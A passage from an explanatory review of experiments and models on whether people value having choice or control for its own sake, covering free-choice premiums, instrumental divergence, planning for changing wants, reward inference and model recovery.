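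"Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" shows that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment freely needs few experiments to infer an agent's rewards, because the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of situations. The rewards remain uncertain only in their scale and in a constant added to all of them, neither of which affects what the agent does. In the paper's simulations on 10-by-10 grids, where the best square had a reward of 10, the best method restricted to a single layout still had an error above 5. However, the simulated agents always acted optimally, unlike people and animals.

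Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a noisy chooser's rewards, up to an added constant, from choices made in two environments with the same rewards but different discounts or sufficiently different dynamics. If the environments are too alike, however, small errors in the measured choice frequencies can become large errors in the inferred rewards. An experimenter cannot simply set a person's discount but can make later rewards less likely by ending some rounds early.

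These methods can separate a player who enjoys entering the hub from one who enjoys the red and blue rooms. With γ = 1, and once each player has adjusted to the change, their preferences for the hub over the corridor would be:

| Change to the map | Enjoys entering the hub (0.4) | Enjoys the red and blue rooms (0.4 each) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Swap the positions of the hub's exits | 0.4 | 0.4 |
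| Charge 0.4 for entering either coloured room | 0 | 0 |
| End half of all rounds in the hub | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Make the corridor lead to the red room | 0.4 | 0 |
| Make the coloured rooms worthless to the player | 0.4 | 0 |

Swapping the exits gives no new information, and neither does charging a fee, because it lowers both totals equally. Making the rooms worthless helps because it removes one of the suspected rewards instead of offsetting it. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives a related example with two grid layouts. Rewards inferred from the first layout work in both, but rewards inferred from the second can fail in the first, even with unlimited feedback.

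Rewards inferred from behaviour can sometimes carry over to other environments without being fully determined. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that observing behaviour in sufficiently varied environments can guarantee this.

However, changing the map can introduce a new ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that if a reward can depend on both the route and the destination, behaviour in one environment may reveal almost nothing about rewards in another. Once the new map connects the corridor to the red room, the player takes a step that was impossible before. She may enjoy the red room only when she has chosen it over the blue one. She would then still prefer the hub after the change, even though entering it gives her no reward. The experimenter would still have learned that the red room alone does not explain her preference.

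These methods for recovering rewards all assume that the subject's behaviour already suits her current rewards. This assumption fails when a cached value fades slowly, and an observer who ignores this will mistake an old reward for a present one. Recording both the first and later choices after a change helps, because a planner who knows of the change adjusts at once and a model-free learner does not.

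An experiment on the value of control should therefore observe the same subject before and after a change in the dynamics, the time horizon or the payoffs. The experimenter should pick a change for which the rival explanations predict different choices, and write down those predictions before collecting data.

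## Matching the payoffs of choosing and not choosing

Before changing anything in the casino, an experimenter has to make the room where people choose pay the same as the room where they don't. If choosing earns more, anyone who likes money will choose, and the money alone explains the preference.

*A free-choice premium in the basal ganglia* (Niv, Langdon and Radulescu, 2015) uses airline meals to illustrate the problem. Most passengers would prefer an airline that offers chicken or pasta to an airline that offers only one of them, because the single dish might not be the one they want. But suppose the single-dish airline had studied a passenger's tastes and served her the dish she would have picked. She would get the same dinner on either flight. If she still preferred the airline with the menu, her reason would have something to do with choosing.

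### Cues that promise a choice

Leotti and Delgado (2011), in *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, measured how people feel about a choice before they make it. Participants chose between two keys on some trials and had to accept the key a computer selected on others. Before each trial, a symbol showed which kind it would be, and participants rated how much they liked each symbol. They preferred the symbols for choice trials, although choosing earned them no more money.

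Leotti and Delgado then added losses in *The Value of Exercising Control Over Monetary Gains and Losses* (2014). When participants stood to win money, they again preferred the choice symbols. When they stood to lose money, they liked both kinds of symbol equally. This counts against the idea that every choice delivers the same fixed bonus, since such a bonus should make choices about losses more attractive too. But in a second experiment, with losses and no gains, participants again preferred the choice symbols. So people can value choice even when they cannot win money, but how much they value it seems to depend on what else the situation offers.

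Ratings cost nothing, though, and a person who likes one symbol better might not give up a cent for it.

### What people give up in order to choose

Munuera and colleagues found that people give up money to choose. In each block of their first experiment, the 58 participants learned about three new pictures, one for the forced option and two for the free option. After training, they chose between the forced and free options on every trial.

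In every block, the forced picture gave a reward as often as the better of the two free pictures. In one block, all three gave a reward half the time. In another, the forced picture and the better free picture did so 75% of the time. In the last, the forced picture and one free picture always gave a reward, and the other free picture never did. This makes the test demanding, because choosing freely can at best match the forced option, and picking the worse free picture earns less.

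Participants chose the free option on 64% of trials, with little difference between the blocks (65%, 62% and 66%). In the all-or-nothing block, free trials earned slightly less than forced trials, with an average of 0.989 rewards compared with exactly 1. Participants also favoured the free option from the start of the test, before they had any experience of deciding between the two options. But they had already made dozens of free choices in training, so this early preference could reflect either an intrinsic reward from choosing or an extra value they had come to place on it before the test.

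The averages hide a group of 16 participants, out of 58, who disliked risk. The model that best fit their choices gave weight to the worst possible outcome of a free choice. Most of the 16 liked choosing when every picture gave a reward half the time, but they liked it less as the gap between the good and the bad picture widened, even though they hardly ever picked the bad one. For 14 of the 16, the best-fitting model also included a bonus for free choice. A person can therefore avoid choosing in one setting and still find some value in it.

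To measure the value of choosing, Munuera and colleagues ran a second experiment with 36 new participants. The two free pictures gave a reward 75% and 25% of the time throughout, while the forced picture's rate rose from 75% to 85% to 95%. Participants chose the free option on 68%, 49% and 39% of trials, respectively. The researchers estimated that the average participant would be indifferent between the options if the forced picture gave a reward 88% of the time. That puts the choice premium at about 0.13 of a reward per trial, or 17% of the better free picture's average reward. Even when the forced picture's rate was 95%, 32 of the 36 participants chose the free option at least sometimes, though some of those choices may have been mistakes or checks for changes.

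Even when payoffs are equal, participants may not believe they are. People often overrate their chances when they pick for themselves, an illusion of control that *Neural Representation of Reward Probability* (Kool, Getz and Botvinick, 2013) used to study how the brain represents odds. A participant with this illusion would pick for herself because she expects to win more. Munuera and colleagues checked for it by asking participants in the second experiment how often each picture paid. The answers were fairly accurate, with no detectable difference in accuracy between free and forced pictures. Participants did overrate the worse free picture, at 35% instead of 25%, but a careless pick would have seemed as good as the forced option only if they had estimated 75% or more.

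### When picking works only some of the time

The same 36 people also played a version in which every picture paid 75% of the time and the computer sometimes swapped the picture they had picked for the other one. It did this on 0%, 15% or 30% of trials, depending on the block. The forced option now had two pictures as well, and the computer selected one at random. Although this gave the forced option plenty of variety, participants still entered the free option 69% of the time when there were no swaps, so a taste for variety does not explain the preference well.

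Swaps sharply reduce control, measured here as the instrumental divergence between the two picks. If the outcome is the picture that ends up selected, divergence falls from 1 bit without swaps to 0.39 bits with 15% swaps and 0.12 bits with 30%. A bonus proportional to divergence would therefore shrink by 88% at the higher swap rate. The preference for free choice fell by only 2.4 and 5.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, although an experiment with 36 participants could have missed a larger decline. The result still fits a bonus for picking better than a bonus for control. It also fits a cached value attached to free choice, which one session would hardly change.

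Participants did react to the swaps from one trial to the next. When swaps were more common, they returned to the free option less often after a forced trial, but repeated it just as often after a free trial. If the computer had kept their pick of picture, they tended to repeat it after a reward and abandon it after no reward. If the computer had swapped the picture, they usually repeated their original pick whether or not they had been rewarded. Munuera and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to hold on to control. A more mundane explanation is that participants recognized that a swapped trial gave no information about the picture they had picked.

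### Options that are equally good to the person choosing

Two lotteries with the same average payout can differ greatly in appeal to someone who dislikes risk, which gives her a reason to want to choose between them even if she doesn't value control for itself. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, therefore matched the options separately for each of 1,422 online participants.

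They first looked for two lotteries between which the participant was indifferent. Lottery A stayed the same, paying 1,600 points with a 75% chance and 600 points otherwise. Lottery B paid either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal chances. Over ten choices between A and B, an algorithm adjusted the larger prize between 1,890 and 2,840 points to find the amount that made the participant indifferent. With a prize of 2,100 points, both lotteries pay 1,350 on average, but a cautious person would need a bigger prize to like B as much as A.

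Each participant then faced her own matched pair of lotteries. In ten further decisions, she could choose between the two herself, at a price, or let an anonymous participant choose for her. Some prices were negative, so she received a bonus for choosing. The anonymous participant earned a fixed fee and had nothing to gain from either lottery. Somebody who cares only about the lotteries should hand over the choice whenever keeping it costs money and keep it whenever it comes with a bonus.

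Of the participants, 53.8% were willing to pay to choose, 19.1% placed no value on choosing, and 27.1% were willing to pay to avoid it. On average, those who wanted to choose would give up 14% of the lottery's expected value to do so, and those who wanted to avoid choosing would give up 9%. The average premium for choosing across all participants was 5.0%.

The large minority who would rather not choose counts against the claim that all people innately like choice. The claim could still be true, since these participants may get some pleasure from choosing but find that the effort, or the prospect of regret, outweighs it. A cached value could explain their preference more directly, because people whose choices have often turned out badly would have learned a negative premium on choosing.

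Nobody can measure indifference exactly, so participants might have paid to choose because they slightly preferred one of the lotteries. Freundt and colleagues tested this by looking at the 49% who had answered most consistently. In this group, the average premium was 5.6%, while any remaining advantage of choosing was less than 1% of the lotteries' value, so imprecise matching can't explain the premium. However, ten points were worth less than a penny, so the average participant paid only a few pence to choose.

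The premium also depended on who or what would choose instead. When a coin toss replaced the anonymous participant, the average premium fell by half, and 46.7% of participants were willing to pay. A participant who gives up the choice loses the same amount of control whether a person or a coin receives it. Some of what looks like a liking for control therefore seems to be a dislike of letting another person decide. As with the hub and the corridor, these decisions measure only the difference between two options, and Freundt and colleagues accept that a positive premium may come from something unpleasant about delegating. They also leave open whether some people like or dislike leaving things to chance.

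In *On the economic value of decision rights*, Meemann (2023) used a similar method in a laboratory and varied the lotteries over eight rounds. On average, her participants paid to choose between lotteries they had said they liked equally. They paid more when the stakes were larger and when the lotteries were riskier. If chance would otherwise decide, they also valued choosing between gains more than choosing between losses. She attributes the premium mainly to a wish for self-determination. She also found signs that people wanted to keep others from interfering, but only when the choice was between losses.

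A fixed intrinsic reward for choosing would not grow with the stakes, but a learned value might, because careful choosing has usually earned people more when more was at stake, and they could expect the same in the laboratory. An intrinsic reward could also be larger for choices that matter more, though, so Meemann's result is evidence only against the simplest form, a fixed reward.

### How equal payoffs can produce unequal values

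These experiments match the options on their payoffs or on how much people like them beforehand. A learner can still come to value options with equal payoffs differently, even if control has never earned her anything and is not a reward in itself.

One way this happens is *selection bias*, which affects the learners described earlier who value a room by its better-looking machine. Suppose that every machine in the casino pays $1 half of the time. The free-choice room has two machines, and the forced-choice room has one. The player tries each machine four times, uses its share of wins as her estimate, and values the free-choice room by whichever of its machines looks better. That machine will have 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 wins with chances of 1, 24, 96, 104 and 31 in 256, so on average it has

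(0 × 1 + 1 × 24 + 2 × 96 + 3 × 104 + 4 × 31) / 256 ≈ 2.55 wins

out of four. Her expected estimate for the free-choice room is therefore 0.637, against 0.5 for the forced-choice room. She has acquired a premium of 0.137 from luck alone.

More experience shrinks this selection bias. Munuera and colleagues gave participants up to 48 free trials in training. If a participant divided 48 trials evenly between two pictures, the bias would be 0.057. But more experience doesn't always eliminate the bias. A learner with a constant learning rate keeps reacting to recent luck. With α = 0.1, she would keep overrating the better-looking machine by roughly 0.065 for as long as she tried both equally often.

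Choosing may also change how much a person likes what she chose. In *choice-induced preference change*, someone who chooses between two equally attractive things comes to value the chosen one more highly. The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which she feels uncomfortable about turning down something just as good and relieves the discomfort by deciding that her pick was better. A forced option gets no such boost, so she ends up with a machine she likes more in the room where she picks.

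Niv and colleagues point out that apparent evidence for this effect can be misleading. A hard decision may push people to work out which option they really prefer, so the chosen option looks better afterwards because they preferred it all along. If choosing does change preferences, it should do so in close decisions like those between the lotteries in Freundt and colleagues' experiment. A participant who expects to grow fond of whichever lottery she picks has a reason to pay for the choice.

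### Learning more from rewards that follow a free choice

In *A reinforcement learning mechanism responsible for the valuation of free choice*, Cockburn, Collins and Frank (2014) proposed that people learn more from a pleasant surprise when their own choice produced it. According to Brown University (2014), where the researchers worked, 80 people played a game with Japanese characters that each had a 20% to 80% chance of winning a point. With six of the characters, participants saw pairs and chose one from each. With another six, the game marked the character in each pair that they had to take.

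The experimenters copied each participant's free choices into her forced trials, so that every freely chosen character had a forced counterpart with the same history. This avoids the problem that Niv and colleagues describe, because a simple learning rule must give both characters the same value. When participants later chose between the two, they preferred the freely chosen character if it had won more often than it lost, but had no preference between losing characters.

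Suppose, for example, that the player multiplies her learning rate by 1.5 when a free choice turns out better than she expected, and otherwise learns as usual. A machine pays $1 with probability p. Her estimate V settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

p × 1.5 × (1 − V) = (1 − p) × V

For a machine that pays 80% of the time, V settles at 0.857 instead of 0.8. The extra 0.057 doesn't fade, because she exaggerates each new win in the same way. Her choices would show the plateau that earlier seemed to indicate an intrinsic reward.

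The difference between this learner and one who enjoys control is partly a matter of description. She makes the same updates as a learner with an ordinary learning rate who receives a bonus equal to half of every pleasant surprise after a free choice. But the bonus disappears once she knows that a machine pays every time, because its payouts no longer surprise her.

This simple rule also raises the value of a machine that pays 20% of the time, to 0.273, but the participants did not favour losing characters they had chosen. Cockburn and colleagues' model fits this result better because it has two sets of neurons in the striatum, one that learns to promote an action and one that learns to hold it back. In the model, a circuit that detects when the brain has selected an action amplifies the dopamine signal that follows an unexpected reward. The amplification helps the brain credit the right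 action, and the extra liking for chosen things is a by-product.

The researchers also examined DARPP-32, a gene that affects how striatal neurons respond to dopamine. Participants with one variant showed the strongest bias for freely chosen characters that won 80% of the time, while the other participants' bias was strongest for those that won 60% of the time. This links the bias to learning in the striatum, but not specifically to amplified dopamine. Niv and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention on trials where they must choose well to earn the reward, and greater attention would also strengthen learning.

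### What the all-or-nothing block rules out

The block in which one free picture always paid and the other never did is useful because several of these explanations predict no lasting premium there:

| Source of the premium | Every picture pays half the time | One free picture always pays, the other never |
|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | Premium that shrinks with experience | No premium |
| Choice-induced preference change | Premium | No premium |
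| Amplified learning after free choice | Lasting premium | Brief premium, then none |
| Cached value from before the experiment | Premium that fades at a pace set by α | Premium that fades at a pace set by α |
| Intrinsic reward for picking | Lasting premium | Lasting premium |

Participants entered the free option on 65% of trials in the first kind of block and 66% in the second. Selection bias cannot explain the 66%, because a picture that pays every time cannot look better than it is. Preference change cannot explain it either, because nobody feels dissonance about turning down a picture that never pays. Both effects may still add to the premium when payoffs are uncertain.

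Amplified learning is harder to rule out. A learner who starts both options at zero and amplifies her free wins by 1.5 approaches the correct value of 1 faster for the free picture. With α = 0.1, after 24 training visits to each option's always-paying picture, she values the free one at 0.98 and the forced one at 0.92, so she starts the test with a premium of 0.06. After another 24 visits to each, the premium is down to 0.006. Munuera and colleagues' participants showed no such decline. A slower learning rate would make the decline more gradual, but the participants had quickly learned which picture paid, so at least some of their learning was fast. Amplified learning probably isn't the whole explanation, though it is still a good one for Cockburn and colleagues' twins, which paid unpredictably.

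### Brain responses to a coming choice

Leotti and Delgado also scanned their participants' brains. *The Inherent Reward of Choice* reports that anticipating a choice came with more activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, which is involved in emotion and motivation. This activity could mean that choice is itself a reward, or only that choice has come to predict reward, since the region also responds to signals that predict reward. Temporal-difference learning explains why the two cases would look alike.

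Suppose a player has a stored value of 0.9 for a symbol that signals a choice and 0.5 for a symbol that signals no choice. Before either appears, she expects the average of 0.7. The choice symbol then produces a prediction error of +0.2 and the other symbol produces one of −0.2, before she has picked anything or received any money. These errors are the same whether the choice symbol is worth 0.4 more because she enjoys picking or because picking used to earn her an extra $0.40. Scanning her when she picks would not help much either, because a fully expected reward produces no prediction error when it arrives.

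In the 2014 experiments on gains and losses, people who liked choosing more, even when they faced losses, also showed more choice-related activity in the ventral striatum. When people choose between having and not having control over a game, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, varies with how much control is worth to them. Such measurements can confirm that a person values a choice, and perhaps how strongly, but they reveal little about where the value came from.

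A learned value might even become a reward. *On the origin of the reward function* (2025) describes *conditioned reinforcement*, in which a neutral signal acquires a cached value because it predicts a reward, and that cached value then counts as a reward in the learner's later decisions. For instance, rats will choose a signal that used to come with food. If choice has become a conditioned reinforcer, then it is rewarding at the moment of choosing, as Leotti and Delgado's title suggests, but only because of the rewards it once brought.

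### What matching leaves in place

When payoffs are well matched, choosing has no present use. Participants in the all-or-nothing block could not earn more by choosing, and Freundt and colleagues' participants had almost nothing to gain from it even by their own standards. A person might still expect a choice to become useful later, when her wants change. Slot-machine experiments on instrumental divergence address that possibility. But even if she doesn't expect this, equal payoffs today do not undo what she learned before the experiment. At the slow learning rate of 0.001 considered earlier, a premium of 0.13, like the one Munuera and colleagues measured, would still be 0.124 after 48 equally paid visits to each option.

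## Ruling out planning for changing wants

Even when payoffs are equal, control can be useful, because the payoffs may become unequal if a person's wants change. Mistry and Liljeholm imitated such changes by varying how much their tokens were worth, and their list of token values shows how much a player could gain from being able to switch.

Their machines all dropped a frequent colour 70% of the time and a shared colour 30% of the time. At the usual prices, the two frequent colours were worth $2 each and the shared colour $1. At other times the shared colour was worth $3, one frequent colour was worth $2 and the other only $1. The average payoffs per play were therefore:

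| Prices | Two different machines, always playing the better one | Two identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | $1.70 | $1.70 |
| Changed | $2.30 | $2.30 or $1.60, depending on their frequent colour |

If prices changed just after a player entered a room with identical machines, she was left with either $2.30 or $1.60, an average of $1.95. In a room with different machines, she could switch machines to be sure of $2.30. Prices changed in about one block out of four, so a player choosing a room at the usual prices could expect to gain about $0.09 more per play in the room with different machines, or roughly $0.50 over a block of six plays. She therefore had a reason to prefer that room even if she got no pleasure from control.

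### Measuring the difference between two machines

The formula for instrumental divergence given earlier is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For colour probabilities of (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0.7), the average T\* is (0.35, 0.3, 0.35), and the first machine's contribution is

0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.35) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3/0.3) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

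The colour the machine never drops adds nothing. By symmetry, the second machine also contributes 0.7 bits, so the mean is 0.7 bits.

This number is the average amount of information that a token's colour gives about which machine dropped it. A frequent colour appears 70% of the time and identifies the machine, which gives one bit. The shared colour gives no information about the machine.

Machine learning researchers use a related measure called *empowerment*, which equals instrumental divergence when the player uses both machines equally often. Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, describe it as the mutual information between actions and outcomes, or how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They argue that an agent rewarded for empowerment will discover relations that become useful later, as when a child who has learned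 to push things with a stick uses it to fetch a toy. Their experiment tests how children and adults use cues about empowerment to intervene effectively. Control is useful in that task, so a preference for it would not show that people value it for itself.

### What the first experiments found

Mistry and Liljeholm's students learned the machines' odds from tokens with no prices on them, so no colour began the game with a higher value. They then chose between rooms in 36 blocks. At the usual prices, they favoured the room with different machines, with an average preference about one standard deviation above chance (d = 1.02). They didn't earn significantly more there ($10.84 against $10.72). Since they picked the machine in both rooms, neither closer attention during free choice nor choice-induced preference change explains the result. The students knew they would receive none of the money,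 though their choices still followed the prices.

In some blocks, the room with identical machines had a higher expected value than the other room by Mistry and Liljeholm's measure ($2.30 against $1.95), and the students showed no significant preference (d = 0.34). When the identical machines paid only $1.60, the students strongly preferred the other room (d = 1.20). Mistry and Liljeholm took this asymmetry as a sign that people gave up money for divergence.

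But the $1.95 is an average over both machines, and students didn't have to play both. A student who stuck to the better one earned $2.30, the same as the best identical machines paid. For that student, the two rooms paid the same in the first kind of block, and the room with different machines paid $0.70 more in the second. A student who cared only about money would have shown the same asymmetry.

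The second experiment, with 24 new students, always offered one *self-play* room, where the student picked the machine, and one *auto-play* room, where the computer alternated between machines. Students chose the room with different machines more often when it was the self-play room (d = 0.49). When the computer played the different machines and the student could pick between identical ones, students chose between the rooms at chance (d = 0.02). They also preferred self-play more strongly when both rooms had different machines than when both had identical ones (d = 0.45).

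Mistry and Liljeholm conclude that variety without control has no appeal. The chance-level result could also arise if a liking for variety and a liking for picking cancelled each other out. The other comparisons are better evidence that control matters, but someone planning for price changes would show the same pattern, because she can profit from a change only if she picks the machine herself and the machines differ.

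### A model in which control is a reward

Norton and Liljeholm repeated the task with real money and a brain scanner in *The Rostrolateral Prefrontal Cortex Mediates a Preference for High-Agency Environments* (2020). They analysed data from 26 people, each paid their winnings from one randomly selected round, up to $15. Again, people chose different machines over identical ones more often when they could pick for themselves.

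The researchers then compared three models of these choices. One valued a room by the average payoff of its machines. Another gave more weight to the better machine, according to how often the participant actually played it, which addresses the problem with the $1.95. The last added a bonus to the average payoff:

room value = expected money + w × instrumental divergence

The researchers estimated the weight w, which is how much a participant likes divergence, separately for each person. They compared the models using the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), a score that measures how badly a model predicts someone's choices and adds a penalty for each adjustable number, so lower is better. Divergence helped to predict choices only when at least one room offered control. For those decisions, the divergence model averaged 18.72, against 22.30 and 21.10 for the models based on money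 alone. When neither room offered control, it did slightly worse than the simple money model, 36.30 against 35.21.

All three models calculated each room's value from the last prices the participant had seen, so none accounted for future price changes. Prices changed every third round on average, after people had committed to a room. A participant who anticipated these changes would place extra value on the same rooms that the divergence model favours. The experiment had only two levels of divergence, zero and 0.7 bits, so it could hardly distinguish a liking for divergence from a plan to use it. The result shows only that the money on offer at the old prices does not fully explain people's choices.

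The scans leave the same question open. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which responds to many kinds of value, followed the room values that included the divergence bonus. So did activity in the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, which other studies have linked to exploration, reasoning and planning. Norton and Liljeholm do not decide whether people learn to like divergence through experience or inherit the preference because it helped their ancestors.

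### Planning over possible gains and losses

In her 2021 review, Liljeholm cited these findings as support for the idea that divergence has intrinsic utility. She tested the alternative in *Flexible control as surrogate reward or dynamic reward maximization* (2022) and changed her conclusion. She recruited 120 people online, who each made 48 room choices with four plays after each choice. They received $5, plus up to $7 from three randomly drawn rounds. Token values, some of them negative, changed every round, and she told participants in the instructions to expect this. They saw the new values only after entering a room.

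She fitted three equations for the value V of a room:

- Money only: V = E + cP
- Divergence as a reward: V = E + cP + wDP
- Planning: V = E + cP + F

E is a running estimate of the money the room has paid, and it works like a cached value. P is 1 if the player picks the machines and 0 if the computer does, so c is a bonus for picking, whatever the machines are. D is the divergence, and w is again how much the player likes divergence. Multiplying by P removes the divergence bonus from auto-play rooms.

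F is the planner's forecast. She considers token values from −$3 to $3 in steps of $1, assumes she will play whichever machine turns out better, and averages her expected payoffs. In an auto-play room F is zero, because she can't avoid the losses, which cancel the gains.

For example, if all combinations of values are equally likely in the room with a divergence of 0.7 bits, the average value is zero for the shared colour and $1.14 for the better of the two frequent colours. The right machine drops that better colour 70% of the time, so F is 0.7 × $1.14 = $0.80 per play. With identical machines, F is zero.

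Someone who plans ahead and someone who enjoys divergence can make different choices. Suppose one room has machines with colour probabilities of (0.2, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.8, 0.2), and another has machines with (0.6, 0, 0.4) and (0.4, 0, 0.6). In both rooms, switching machines moves 20 percentage points of probability from one colour to another, so F is $0.23 in both, but the divergence is 0.2 bits in the first room and only 0.029 bits in the second. A planner would value the rooms equally, whereas somebody who enjoyed divergence would get about seven times as much extra value from the first room as from the second.

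The planning model fitted people's choices best. Its scores were lower than those of the money-only model by d = 0.41 and lower than those of the divergence model by d = 2.07. Here d measures how consistent a difference is across people, not how large it is, so a small penalty that applies to everyone can produce a very large d. The divergence model has such a penalty because it has one more adjustable number than the others, which adds about 2.4 points to everyone's score if the score counts 48 choices per person. The comparison with the money-only model is fairer, since planning adds no adjustable number.

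Liljeholm also found that people's choices implied they valued extra divergence more when only the more divergent room let them avoid one colour completely. She suggests that they wanted to be able to avoid a colour that might cost them money. This pattern was significant only when they could pick for themselves in the more divergent room (d = 0.22). However, the less divergent room in that comparison had identical machines, and people avoided identical machines even when the computer was playing, which none of the three models predicts. Liljeholm suggests that people may have disliked the slightly less predictable outcomes in those rooms, or just disliked identical machines.

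The overall preference for divergence was also small. People chose the more divergent room 58% of the time when they could pick in both rooms and 54% when the computer picked in both. About half of the preference remained when people couldn't use the divergence, so neither planning nor a taste for control explains that half.

### Can people judge a room by what it might be good for?

*Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control* (Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz, 2025) defines the sense of control as readiness to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet. The 71 participants chose between virtual rooms before a gold coin appeared at a random place. The rooms differed in how many moves they allowed and in how reliably each move led to the same place. Once the coin had appeared, the experimenter made the best available move for the participant.

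Participants therefore never picked a move themselves, and could judge a room only by its usefulness. For 50 of the 71, the best-fitting model based a room's value on how easily someone could reach the places where the coin might appear, and it predicted more than 80% of their choices. Another 17 seemed to count the available moves. This makes planning for unknown rewards a credible explanation of the slot-machine results, though not necessarily in the form that Liljeholm tested. The version of the model that simply maximises expected reward fitted none of the 50. Two thirds of them gave extra weight to places they might reach, and the rest to places they were certain to reach.

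### The bonus that planning does not explain

The winning planning equation still contains cP, the bonus for picking. When the machines are identical, F is zero and planning gives no reason to care who picks, but the bonus still favours the self-play room. Liljeholm's result therefore offers an explanation for the preference for divergence, but not for the preference for choosing.

Liljeholm's bonus, like the one Munuera and colleagues fitted, could be an intrinsic reward or a value cached before the experiment. She also does not report how well the planning model does without the bonus, so her comparison does not show how much of the preference for self-play the bonus is needed to explain.

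Questionnaire results suggest that planning may not fully explain the choice of self-play rooms. People who reported more unusual perceptions and beliefs chose these rooms less often (r = −0.34). Liljeholm interprets this to mean that such people feel in control even where they have none, so the lack of control in an auto-play room puts them off less. She acknowledges that if the feeling of control affects choices, this fits better with control being a reward than with planning.

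Munuera and colleagues' experiments are harder to explain as planning for changing wants, because all their pictures offered the same kind of reward. In the all-or-nothing block, a participant had no second outcome to switch to if her wants changed. She might still have expected the pictures to start giving rewards at different rates, since nobody had guaranteed that they wouldn't.

### Checking whether the fit can recover the right model

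A winning score is good evidence only if the losing model would have won had it been true. Researchers check this by *model recovery*. They simulate many players who follow one of the models, with realistic noise and the same number of choices as the real participants. They then fit every candidate model to each simulated player and count how often each one wins. Repeating this for the other models shows which ones the experiment can't reliably tell apart.

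Suppose the planning model wins for 90 out of 100 simulated planners but also for 60 out of 100 simulated players who enjoy divergence. A win for planning in a real participant would favour planning by only 90 to 60, or 1.5 to 1. If the planning model won for only 5 of the 100 players who enjoy divergence, the same result would favour planning by 18 to 1.

Liljeholm's comparison runs a real risk of such confusion. The divergence model's extra parameter has to make a participant's choices about 3.3 times as likely to offset its penalty of 2.4 points. A weak preference for divergence might not do that in 48 choices, and one of the other models would then win even though the preference was real.

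Liljeholm also tested *parameter recovery* by simulating 1,000 gamblers with known learning rates, noise and bonuses, then checking whether fitting the correct model returned those numbers. The estimated liking for divergence correlated with the true one at 0.48, the weakest result among the parameters, even though each simulated gambler made 1,000 room choices, compared with 48 for real participants. Planners earned the most money in the simulations, which gives people a reason to plan but doesn't show that they do.

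Norton and Liljeholm reported an unusual form of model recovery, in which each model scored better on choices it had generated than on choices from the other models. This compares one model across several sets of data, but choosing between explanations requires comparing several models on the same data. A model can score better on its own choices because they are less noisy, and a rival model might score even better on those same choices.

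Even successful model recovery only distinguishes the models that the researchers thought to include. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) gives an example. Other researchers had reported that people deliberately adjust how much evidence they require before deciding, but features of the task and a different model of the decision could account for those findings. In the slot-machine studies, participants avoided identical machines on auto-play, which suggests that the right model may not yet be among the candidates. A better comparison would include a player who both plans and enjoys divergence, versions of each model without the bonus for picking, and a dislike of identical machines.

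### The missing condition

When control really is useful, better models can only partly show whether people value it for itself. A more direct test would fix the token values for the whole experiment and tell people so. Mistry and Liljeholm raised this possibility in 2016. They thought the preference for control might then shrink or vanish, or might persist because wants in everyday life keep changing. The two later slot-machine experiments kept changing the token values, and Modirshanechi and colleagues' coins always appeared after people had chosen a room.

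In one version of the test, both groups would learn the same machines and start at the usual prices. One group would face price changes as before, while the other would keep the usual prices throughout. For the second group, the gain from having different machines would fall from about $0.09 per play to zero. A planner who believed the prices would stay the same would have no reason to prefer the room with different machines. If people still preferred it, and more strongly than on auto-play, they would be acting on a cached value or an intrinsic reward.

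The announcement would have to convince people, because anyone who suspected a trick would still plan for a change. The experimenter could print the prices permanently on the machines and pay people for correctly predicting the next round's prices. Real money would be better than pretend money or food, because someone who has eaten enough chocolate may start to prefer crisps even if the experimenter changes nothing.

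If fixing the prices removed an effect as large as the one in Mistry and Liljeholm's first experiment (d = 1.02), just over 20 people per group would be enough to detect the difference nine times out of ten. If it removed an effect as small as the gap between self-play and auto-play in Liljeholm's 2022 data (d = 0.20), each group would need about 525 people.

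## Separating a lifetime of learning from the act of choosing

Fixed prices would stop people from planning for a change in their wants, but people would still come to the experiment with decades of experience of choosing. In a 2015 book chapter, Leotti, Cho and Delgado proposed that this history explains why people like to choose. As Shoval, Karsh and Eitam summarise the idea in *Choosing to choose or not* (2022), people have so often chosen and then received the outcome they preferred that choosing has itself become attractive. In 2010, Leotti and colleagues had argued that the desire for control is innate, though they allowed that experience could change it.

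Under this proposal, the choice premium is a cached value like the casino player's, but built up over a lifetime. It could grow even when the options are equally good. Shoval and colleagues point out that if people come to like whatever they have chosen, the extra liking could reinforce choosing.

Ly and colleagues, who include Delgado, add that people who repeatedly have control in particular settings build up a general belief about how controllable things are. Like a cached value, this belief could make an adult prefer to choose in a task she has never seen.

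### Opening boxes

Shoval and colleagues ran the most direct test of the proposal. If people learn to value control over decades, that value should not depend much on whether they have made choices in the last ten minutes. The researchers therefore compared people who had just tried choosing with people who had only read about it.

In the basic task, two closed boxes appeared on a screen, and the participant clicked on one to see whether it held 1, 3 or 5 points. In one block of 50 trials she could open either box. In another block a green rectangle marked the box she had to open, and the other box stayed shut if she clicked on it. The points came in the same fixed order in both blocks, whichever boxes she opened. She then decided whether she or the computer would choose in a third block, which never took place.

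Participants had no control, because opening the other box would have made no difference. But they didn't know this, and they believed the points were worth money. The task therefore measures how much people like to pick when they think their pick might matter.

In the first experiment, 81% of 107 students preferred to choose for themselves, as did 88% of 56 students in a replication. On average, they thought they had earned about the same in both blocks, but they enjoyed choosing more (6.5 against 5.0 on a nine-point scale in the first experiment). Students who had enjoyed choosing more, compared with following the rectangle, were more likely to want to choose again, but their estimates of their winnings did not predict their decision.

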